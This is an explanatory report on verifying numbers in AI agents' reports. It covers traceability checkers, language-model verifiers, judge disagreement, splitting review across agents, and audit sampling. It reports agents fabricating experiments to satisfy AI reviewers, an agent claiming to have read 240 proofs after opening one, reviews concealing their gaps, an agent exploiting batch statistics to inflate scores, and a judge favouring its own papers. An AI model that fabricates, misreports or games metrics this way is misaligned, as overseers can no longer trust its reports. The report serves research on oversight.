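The obvious automated test is to search the agent's files for each reported number. In this example, the search would find 288 in the sales plan and pass it. In the two labelled samples, it accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues made numbers wrong by adding 7 to the last digit, the search still found a match for 88% of them, because the files contain so many numbers that almost any value appears somewhere.

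They therefore built a checker that also tests whether the matching entry describes the right thing. It uses no language model and works in four steps:

1. *Value match*. The program finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number. For a percentage, it also accepts the equivalent fraction, so 0.0804 matches 8.04%.
2. *Context score*. It compares the words around the reported number with the words that label each entry, such as a column heading or file name. It keeps the highest score.
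3. *Decoy values*. It repeats the scoring for ten slightly different numbers. These differ from the reported number by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in the last decimal place, in either direction.
4. *Verdict*. The number is "certified" if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's. It is "untraced" if nothing suitable matches its value, and "unattributed" otherwise.

If *C* is the set of words around the reported number and *E* the set that labels an entry, the context score is

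|*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|).

The numerator counts the words that the text and the label share. Suppose the text has four relevant words and the label has three, two of them shared. Together they have five different words, so the score is 2 / (√5 × √4), or 0.45. A label with thirty words that shared the same two would score only 0.18, which stops long, general labels from matching everything.

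Two numbers from the study show how the steps work together.

| | 0.8749 | 0.1000 |
|---|---|---|
| What the paper reports | An entropy, in bits, from a simulation | A result for one type of encoder |
| Entries with a matching value | 2 | 24 |
| Best match | An entropy of 0.87487 bits | A configuration setting |
| Context score | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Verdict | Certified | Unattributed |
| Human label | Traceable | Wrong source |

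A search for 0.1000 would have found 24 matches and accepted the figure. The checker rejected it, but its score was only 0.01 below the threshold.

The context score is the main protection against misattribution. Among the 211 labelled numbers that were real claims, 76% of those with a matching value were traceable, compared with 92% of those that also reached the required score. The decoys didn't improve on this, but they protect against coincidental matches. The program certified 18.9% of the deliberately wrong numbers when it used the context score alone, and 1.3% when it also used the decoys.

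Such a program also has to exclude the document it is checking, including any drafts. During development, the researchers noticed that their program was treating the agent's finished paper as evidence, so a number in the paper could match itself. An overseer that searches a company's shared folder for 288 could make the same mistake if the folder contains a draft of version C.

### Starting from the label

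This checker would need changes before it could help with a sales report. It ignores whole numbers, because in research papers these are mostly counts, years and labels. In version C, it would skip all the sales figures and the unit count.

Even if the program included whole numbers, it might certify the 288. The entry in the sales plan probably has a label like "sales, West, plan", which shares two words with the report's "Sales, West", and no nearby decoy would match anything. The program starts from the value and then checks whether the label fits, so it never checks the entry for the West's actual sales, which is 198.

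An auditor would instead work out which record should contain the West's sales for the year, then read the value. An overseer should do the same wherever the records are orderly enough, as a sales ledger usually is. A research agent's files are often too disorderly for this. They can contain thousands of entries with abbreviated names, and finding the right one is most of the difficulty.

Agents could make the search unnecessary by attaching the source to each figure. For version C, the source might be the database query that produced the West's sales, which the overseer could rerun. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend inserting values into reports directly from result files, which they expect would have prevented most of the misattribution they saw. The developers of another research system found that automatically converting results into finished tables greatly reduced copying errors.

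### Why "not certified" doesn't mean false

The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled claims, and 78 of those were traceable, a precision of 92%. On papers the researchers had set aside until the rules were final, it was right about 27 of 29.

These rates may be slightly generous. Both annotators belonged to the research team, and when one of them relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, a quarter of the labels changed, all towards "wrong source". However, the annotators agreed on 94% of the numbers they both labelled in the papers set aside for the final test.

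The checker trades coverage for this precision. It certified only about 23% of the claims in the papers, after correction for how the researchers chose their sample. It left 126 of the labelled claims uncertified, and 80 of those were traceable. Someone who treated every uncertified number as false would catch the 46 unsupported numbers but wrongly reject the 80 traceable ones.

The researchers examined 37 traceable numbers that the program had missed. In 13 cases, the program had found the right entry but given it too low a score, usually because the sentence contained several numbers and many unrelated words. In 6 cases, decoys matched equally well, as happens in large tables of similar results. In the other 18, a different entry had the highest score. All of these misses come from limits of the search, so they are not evidence against the agent.

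### A language model as verifier

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave the task to Claude Opus 5.5. For each number, the model received the written labelling guide, the surrounding text and the same three entries the annotators saw. It accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the checker accepted 7. All 19 were real values from the wrong source.

The comparison looks different when we include the numbers each method rejected. The table shows what would happen if an overseer flagged every number a method didn't accept.

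| Method | Unsupported numbers flagged | Traceable numbers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 3 of 53 (6%) | 0 of 158 |
| Checker | 46 of 53 (87%) | 80 of 158 (51%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34 of 53 (64%) | About 8 of 158 (5%) |

The model's *d′* is about 2.0 and the checker's is about 1.1. The model accepted more misattributed numbers mainly because it accepted twice as many numbers overall. On the 129 claims the researchers hadn't used for tuning, 89% of the numbers each method accepted were correctly attributed.

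The model therefore seems to be the better judge of the two, at least when given the right evidence. The checker had already chosen the three candidates, so the model didn't have to search thousands of entries. It still missed more than a third of the unsupported numbers, which is a concern for an overseer.

The checker and the model work well together. Both accepted 52 numbers in the set of 129, and 51 of those were traceable. Among numbers the checker didn't certify, the model was right 80% of the time when it answered "traceable". Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify what it can and using the model to decide which of the remaining numbers a person should look at first.

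### Comparing agents

The researchers ran the checker on 99 of the papers, which contained 14,577 numbers. Most of the others had files too large to process. The checker certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6-Astra's papers and 63% in those of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Sol. For each of the other seven agents, it certified between 8% and 17%.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the OpenAI agents' numbers really are more traceable, and that their files aren't just easier for the checker to read. They base this on the labelled sample, where the checker certified 50% of the traceable numbers from GPT-5.6-Sol and 49% of those from all the other agents combined.

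That evidence is weak, because the researchers chose the sample so that about 40% of the numbers from each paper were ones the checker had certified. This pushes the two rates together, whatever their true values. The paper's other figures suggest that the rates differ. The checker certifies about a third of traceable numbers overall, but if it certified 76% of GPT-6-Astra's numbers and was usually right, it must have certified well over half of that agent's traceable ones. Part of the gap between agents may therefore come from clearer labels in the result files, which help an overseer but are not the same as accurate reporting.

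The official judge gave Claude Opus 5.5's papers high marks for integrity, but the checker certified only 14% of their numbers, although 99% of the values appeared somewhere in the agent's files. On average, only two or three of the judge's criteria per paper concerned whether numbers could be traced, so it mostly looked at headline results. The agent may have reported those correctly and been careless with the rest, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they read only 14 of its uncertified numbers. Some of those were traceable after all, while the agent had calculated others as it wrote and never saved them.

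A check of headline figures could catch version C, whose total is wrong. It would miss a wrong regional figure when the total is correct, unless the overseer also added up the column.

### How much depends on the judge

To test whether the integrity verdicts depended on the judge, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same prompt, criteria and scoring code. Claude passed 12, while GPT-6-Astra had passed 6. The two judges agreed on 22 of the 30 papers. Of the other eight, Claude passed seven and GPT-6-Astra passed one.

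Random variation doesn't explain much of this. When either judge graded the same paper again, it gave the same answer on at least 93% of the criteria, but the two judges agreed on only 82%. Nobody has determined which judge was right where they disagreed. The software that ran the judges also differed, so the model may not be the only cause.

GPT-6-Astra was both the official judge and one of the nine agents, and it gave its own papers the best results, passing 11 of 15. The Anthropic judge also found the fewest faults in the OpenAI agents' papers, which is some evidence against favouritism. Compared with the official judge, the Anthropic judge was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but with so few papers this difference could easily be due to chance.

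An overseer's pass rate therefore means little unless readers know which model did the judging and how it ran. Comparisons between agents scored by the same judge seem more reliable, although 30 papers are too few to establish this.

### Reviewers who see only the manuscript

Both judges could open the agents' code and logs. Many AI reviewers can't, so they may reward invented results. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that extends an existing research paper, writes up the results and revises the draft in response to comments from AI reviewers. When a reviewer complained that there were too few ablation studies (experiments that remove part of a method to measure what it contributes), the writing agent often invented some, and the review score then went up.

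The reviewers had no way to notice, since they saw only the text and sometimes the figures. Telling the agent not to invent data wasn't enough to stop it. Giving it detailed, well-organized summaries of the real results helped more, but the final papers still described a few experiments that were never run. These were mostly in secondary analyses, which human readers are also less likely to check.

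For one of the three original papers, an AI reviewer scored two of the system's follow-ups higher than the one Miyai and colleagues chose to publish. When the researchers read those two, they found more invented numbers and claims than in the one they published.

These are developers' observations of one system, so they don't give a detection rate. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) cites an experiment by Luo and colleagues that measured how much access to working files helps auditors find hidden flaws in the methods of AI-produced research. The set of cases was balanced, so guessing would be right about half the time. Auditors were right 53.7% of the time with only the manuscript and 81.5% of the time with the code, logs and other working files.

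A reviewer with only the manuscript can catch a carelessly invented result, for example when GRIM or statcheck shows that the reported statistics are impossible. But if an invented result is consistent with everything else in the paper, nothing in the manuscript would expose it.

Letting the overseer check the files needn't add much time compared with the work itself. The agents in *Into the Unknown* took 1,943 hours to produce their 135 submissions, and grading took 63 hours, or about 28 minutes per submission. The agent also has to keep the files, which is the harder requirement. Lee and colleagues found that 128 of the submissions had missing or inadequate files or records.

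### True records and sound experiments

A figure can match its record and still be false, because the record may be wrong. With the fake $90,000 sale, for example, the report would agree with the ledger. The overseer can go further back, to the invoice, the dispatch note and the customer's order, but a fraudster can forge those too. Under the PCAOB's standard on evidence, auditors don't have to be experts in authenticating documents, but they must do more work if something suggests a document isn't genuine.

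The usual remedy is to ask someone outside the company. The AUASB's guidance gives the example of managers who might invoice sales before shipping the goods because they are under pressure to meet earnings targets. Auditors can ask customers to confirm the delivery terms and any right to return the goods, as well as the amounts they owe.

A simpler problem with AI agents is that the agent may have produced the record itself. If it exports the sales data to a spreadsheet and writes the report from that spreadsheet, a mistake in the export will appear in both. The PCAOB's standard has a similar rule for companies that give their auditors electronic information from an outside source. The auditors must test whether the company has changed the information, or test the controls that would prevent changes. An overseer of version C should query the sales database directly, through an account the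 agent can't use, and make sure the agent doesn't have permission to edit the entries.

An experiment can be recorded accurately and still be unsound. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker certifies only that a recorded result supports a number. In one of Miyai and colleagues' projects, the task was to distinguish images of familiar kinds of object from images of unfamiliar kinds. The test program processed the images in batches, each containing only one of the two types. The coding agent repeatedly wrote methods that adjusted each image's score using statistics from the whole batch, which revealed information about the image's type and improved the results.

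The program did produce those improved scores, so a paper reporting them would match its logs exactly. According to Miyai and colleagues, a human expert in the field would immediately see that the adjustment was invalid.

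## Dividing the review among several agents and people

An expert who could spot an invalid method probably doesn't have time to trace every number in a paper. A program can trace thousands of numbers but wouldn't detect an invalid method. It therefore makes sense to share a review among programs, models and people, and to split a long set of documents among several agents.

However, splitting the documents creates a new way to miss an error. Suppose one agent reads the file with version A's regional sales, and another reads the file with its stated total. The first sees sales of 412, 287 and 198, and the second sees a total of 987 and growth of almost 10%. Each set of figures looks normal on its own, so both agents truthfully report that their file contains no problems, and nobody adds up the regional sales to find that they come to 897.

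### Conflicts split between workers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured how often conflicts disappear this way in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, the study with 73 numeric mismatches planted across 11 due-diligence tasks. Each task asked for a report on anything in a folder of documents that should worry a buyer. The instructions didn't mention the planted changes. The researchers compared three rules:

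- *No delegation*: one agent reads the documents and writes the report.
- *Optional delegation*: a lead agent can read the documents itself and can also create workers to help.
- *Required delegation*: each worker reads an assigned part of the folder, and the lead combines their findings without opening the documents.

GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each did every task twice under each rule, which gave 438 chances per rule to detect a mismatch. Each task had the same budget under all three rules. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each report flagged each mismatch and whether it compared the two figures accurately.

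| Rule | Agents read both figures | Lead had both figures | Report flagged the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delegation | 50.2% | 50.2% | 16.2% |
| Optional | 62.8% | 54.8% | 24.2% |
| Required | 68.7% | 24.4% | 13.2% |

Required delegation increased reading but not detection. The workers read both figures for 301 mismatches but passed both on for only 106 of them (35.2%). Detection fell from 16.2% to 13.2%, a difference of only 13 mismatches that could easily be due to chance. The lack of an increase is more surprising, since the agents had read 81 more complete pairs.

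The researchers then divided the 301 pairs by who had read them and looked up how the single agent had done on the same cases.

| Who read the two figures | Pairs | Flagged with required delegation | Flagged by a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker read both | 111 | 34.2% | 22.5% |
| Different workers read one each | 190 | 10.0% | 18.9% |

Delegation helped when one worker had both figures and hurt when the figures were split between workers. A worker that sees only one figure has little reason to mention it, and workers left out at least one figure for 73.2% of the split pairs. But they also did so for 50.5% of the pairs that a single worker had read. Many workers therefore probably failed to compare the figures even when they had read both.

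Leads also missed conflicts after receiving both figures. They flagged 72.2% of the pairs that came from one worker, but only 17.1% of those split between two workers. In many cases, a worker that sent both figures had probably already noticed the conflict, so the lead only had to repeat the warning.

Better handoffs alone might not raise detection to the rate with optional delegation. If the workers had passed on the other 195 pairs and the leads had flagged 17.1% of them, detection would have risen only to about 21%.

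All three models had their highest detection rates with optional delegation, though it's not clear why. Claude Haiku 5.5 created workers in every run, and its detection rate rose from 15.8% to 30.1%. The two GPT models created workers in fewer than half of their runs, and for each model those workers supplied both figures for only one of 146 mismatches. That can't explain the GPT models' smaller gains (from 15.8% to 23.3% and from 17.1% to 19.2%), which may partly be due to chance.

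Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only planted numeric conflicts, with two runs per model. Requiring delegation also changed three things at once. It forced the lead to use workers, divided the documents and stopped the lead from reading them. The researchers suggest giving every team the same evidence and varying only which agent receives it. The models were also among their makers' cheaper ones, and stronger models might pass on more information.

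### Why delegation helped with other errors

Another experiment seems to contradict this one. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had six models from Anthropic and OpenAI review large collections of files, such as the code of a billing service or 240 mathematical proofs. Each collection contained one to four planted defects. The models reported 69.6% of the defects when the instructions required them to use workers, and 49.9% when the instructions prohibited it.

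This is probably because most of these defects were in a single file. One was a fraud alarm whose response someone had switched off, and a worker that read that file had all the evidence it needed. The result may also partly reflect how much the agents read, since they had no common budget and delegation may have led to more reading.

Dividing the files among reviewers seems to suit errors confined to one place, but not contradictions between places. A direct test would plant both kinds of error in the same documents.

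Delegation can also make it harder to know what the reviewers read. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as opened if the agents saw even one line that was unique to it. By this generous standard, 342 of 600 reviews without workers were incomplete, compared with 195 of 600 with workers. But with workers, the share of incomplete reviews that hid the gap or claimed full coverage rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Misleading reviews still fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs, because far fewer reviews were incomplete.

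In one run of the main experiment, where agents could choose whether to delegate, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported reading all of them in full. An overseer should therefore check which files an agent opened in the log rather than rely on the agent's account.

Workers may also fail to report that they couldn't do a check. In an example from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a worker looking up GDP growth couldn't open the World Bank's website and didn't tell the lead, which kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. If a worker can't open the sales ledger and doesn't say so, the lead may assume the figures matched.

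Lead agents rarely seem to check their workers' claims themselves. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) reports no case in which an agent reopened a document to test another agent's factual claim, although agents occasionally reran calculations. A lead that doesn't reopen the documents could add up its workers' figures correctly and not notice that one of them was wrong.

A worker can remove an error by accident when passing on what it read. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof, the runs that approved it restated the wrong step in its correct form. Similarly, a worker summarizing version A might write that the regions had "total sales of 897" and never mention the report's figure of 987. The lead would then see only the correct total, with no sign of the error in the report.

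### Keeping related figures together

Wrong sums may get lost in handoffs even more easily than numeric mismatches, because the lead needs more figures to detect one. If workers pass on both figures of a pair 35.2% of the time, and pass on each figure independently, they pass on a given figure about 59% of the time. The lead would then receive all four of version A's sales figures 12% of the time (0.593⁴). The real rate is probably higher when the regions are in one table, since a worker would tend to report or omit them together.

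One remedy is to divide the work by arithmetic relation instead of by document, so that the same reviewer receives 412, 287, 198 and 987 wherever they appear. A program would first have to extract the figures and their labels from every file.

Another option is to add a pass over all the material together. The UK audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), describes a hypothetical tool for summarizing board minutes in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026). A model summarizes each meeting separately, then reviews all the minutes together for themes that emerge only over the whole period. A final step combines the results.

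The agents could also share a ledger of figures. Each worker would enter every figure it read, with its label, unit, period and location. A program would then compare entries for the same quantity and check that the parts of each total add up to it. In version A, it would find the gap of 90 even if neither worker suspected anything. The main weakness of this method would be inconsistent labels, such as "West" in one file and "Western region" in another.

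Zhang and colleagues cite StateFuse, a shared memory for agents that preserves conflicting claims, but no one seems to have published a test of using a ledger like this to review reports.

The simplest solution for a short document is to keep it whole. A summary like the sales report easily fits in one prompt. Zhang and colleagues also cite a study by Tran and Kiela (2026) in which single agents matched or beat teams on multi-step questions when both could use the same amount of reasoning.

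### The audit risk model

Auditors have a formula for deciding how much checking to do. AccountingTools' *Audit risk model definition* gives it as

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

*Audit risk* is the chance of approving accounts that contain a material error. *Inherent risk* is the chance that such an error arises. *Control risk* is the chance that the company's own controls fail to stop it, and *detection risk* is the chance that the auditor misses it.

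Suppose an agent makes an error in 10% of its reports, and its own checks miss half of these errors. The overseer then receives an error in 5% of reports. If the company can accept an audit risk of 1%, the overseer's detection risk can be at most

0.01 / (0.10 × 0.50) = 20%,

which means that it needs a recall of at least 80%.

Critics of the formula object that multiplying the risks treats them as independent. An article in the Journal of Accountancy (2000) reports the argument that the risks depend on each other and that ignoring this can bias the estimate. According to *Research Summary 1* (2000), the formula won't give proper results unless auditors consider each risk in relation to the others.

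Suppose half of an AI agent's reports are easy and half are hard. The agent makes an error in 2% of the easy reports, and its checks miss 10% of those errors. It makes an error in 18% of the hard reports, and its checks miss 90% of those. Averaged over the two kinds of report, the error rate is 10% and the miss rate is 50%, so the formula predicts that errors will reach the overseer in 5% of reports. The actual share is 8.2%, because the agent makes most of its errors in the hard reports, where its checks are weakest.

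Woodhead (1997), in *The other audit risk*, raises a different objection, that the formula covers the risk of accepting wrong figures but not the risk of rejecting correct ones. An overseer that flagged every report would score perfectly under the formula, with a detection risk of zero. Anyone using the formula for AI overseers should therefore also limit false alarms, especially when errors are rare.

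### Checks that miss the same errors

The same problem arises when an overseer combines two checks. Suppose one check misses 40% of errors and another misses 50%. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.40 × 0.50 = 20% of errors. But if the weaker check also misses every error that the better one misses, together they miss 40%, and the weaker check adds nothing.

In general, if the checks miss shares *a* and *b* of the errors, and their misses have a correlation of *φ*, the share that both miss is

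*ab* + *φ*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

| How the misses are related | Errors that both checks miss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Each check catches everything the other misses | 0 |
| Independent | 20 |
| Correlation of 0.39 | 30 |
| The weaker check catches nothing the better one misses | 40 |

The correlation of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), in which nine language models labelled about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. With *k* judges and an average correlation of *φ*, the number of independent judges that would provide as much evidence is

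*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

About half of the mistakes on those 51 items were incorrect "contradiction" labels, so a panel of AI reviewers could unanimously support a false alarm.

The FRC recommends having one model review another's work, because models differ in their abilities and biases. This may help, but probably less than the number of reviewers suggests. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones. Errors were less correlated between different models (0.24 on average) than between two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training (0.36 to 0.39), but they were still not independent. These judges were comparing answers, and the correlations might be different when reviewers look for wrong sums.

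A better way to get independent checks is probably to choose ones that fail for different reasons. Adding up a column can go wrong if a line is missing and the overseer doesn't know it, while a query to the sales database can go wrong if someone entered a sale incorrectly. But the two checks can still fail together if they use figures from the same faulty extraction.

Feedback can also cause several checks to miss the same error. Version A failed both footing and the ratio test. After two rounds of objections, the agent produced version C, which passed both. An overseer should therefore trace every figure that an agent changes in response to an objection, even if the new version passes the check that prompted the change.

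### Checking 30 figures out of 200

A person can't trace every figure in a long report, so auditors often check a sample. Suppose a report contains 200 figures, of which 3 are wrong, and someone checks 30 at random. The chance that the sample contains none of the wrong ones is

(170 × 169 × 168) / (200 × 199 × 198) = 61.2%,

so the reviewer has only a 38.8% chance of finding at least one. To raise this to 95%, they would have to check 126 figures.

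Random sampling is inefficient when other evidence shows where to look. If ratio tests narrowed the search to 60 figures that included all 3 wrong ones, checking 30 of those at random would find at least one error 88% of the time.

A weak check of every figure can also be more likely to find an error than a perfect check of a few. If a program catches each wrong figure independently with probability *p*, its chance of catching at least one of the three is 1 − (1 − *p*)³, which is higher than 38.8% whenever *p* is above about 15%.

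In the study of research papers, the language-model verifier flagged 64% of unsupported numbers and 5% of traceable ones. At those rates, it would catch at least one of the three errors 95% of the time. It would flag about 12 figures, 10 of them correct, so a person would have fewer figures to check than in the random sample. But if the three errors had the same cause, the verifier might miss all three, and its chance of catching at least one could be as low as 64%.

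The FRC says that an audit tool that covers every transaction may provide less conclusive evidence about each one than traditional detailed work does, so firms shouldn't overstate how persuasive its results are.

### A trial on a real audit

The accounting firm KPMG tried this broader approach in 2026, according to *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans in FTSE 250* (Ingham, 2026). The firm used dozens of AI agents to check the accounts of an unnamed company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized British companies, while its staff carried out the normal audit.

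In a KPMG trial, staff told AI agents what to do, supplied data from earlier audits, checked the work throughout and signed off on the results (Kobie, 2026, *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme*). Cath Burnet, KPMG's head of audit in the UK, said that the AI audit agreed with the normal one in most cases, and that AI lets auditors test all of a client's data where they might previously have taken a sample. She also said that the technology couldn't yet handle thousands of audits.

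The trial shows that a large firm can run such a system on real accounts, but it doesn't show how many errors the system finds. The press reports give no recall or false positive rate. Agreement with the human audit can't replace these figures, because two audits that miss the same error also agree. Planting known errors in a copy of the accounts would be more informative.

### Code, models and people

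The results so far suggest the following division of work. It is an inference, since no experiment seems to have tested the whole arrangement.

| Who | What they check |
|---|---|
| Code, on every report | Totals whose parts are listed, repeated figures, growth rates and other percentages, the database query behind each figure, and which files the reviewers opened |
| A model, where a check needs interpretation | Which figures must add up, whether a record describes the right quantity, what a figure should roughly be, and whether an explanation covers the whole difference |
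| A person, in a small number of cases | Gaps that an unlisted item might explain, confirmation from customers or banks, whether a difference matters, whether the method is sound, and a sample of reports that passed |

The case for using code is the strongest, because Panda's program raised no false alarms when the rules it checked had to hold. The FRC also recommends using fixed rules to test whether an AI tool's figures are consistent, and separate tools for calculations.

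The claim checker and the language-model verifier were more reliable when they agreed, which is some evidence for using models to match records to figures. The evidence for having models form expectations still comes from experiments with human auditors.

With version C, the program would find a gap when it reran the query for the West's sales. A model would check whether the query covered actual sales for the right year, since a query for the wrong period could produce the same gap. If the query was correct, the overseer would reject the report, and a person would be needed only if the agent disputed the record.

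The FRC warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. It suggests that a human reviewer could form an independent view and compare it with the tool's. The experiments on auditors support forming that view before seeing the tool's verdict, though this takes the reviewer longer than approving a finished answer.

People should also spend some of their time checking reports that raised no alarm, since otherwise nobody learns what the overseer misses. But if someone fully checks 60 such reports and finds no errors, the same kind of confidence interval as before still includes error rates of up to 6%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 380 reports without an error. At eight reports a week, that would take almost a year, and by then the company would probably have replaced both the agent and the overseer with newer models.
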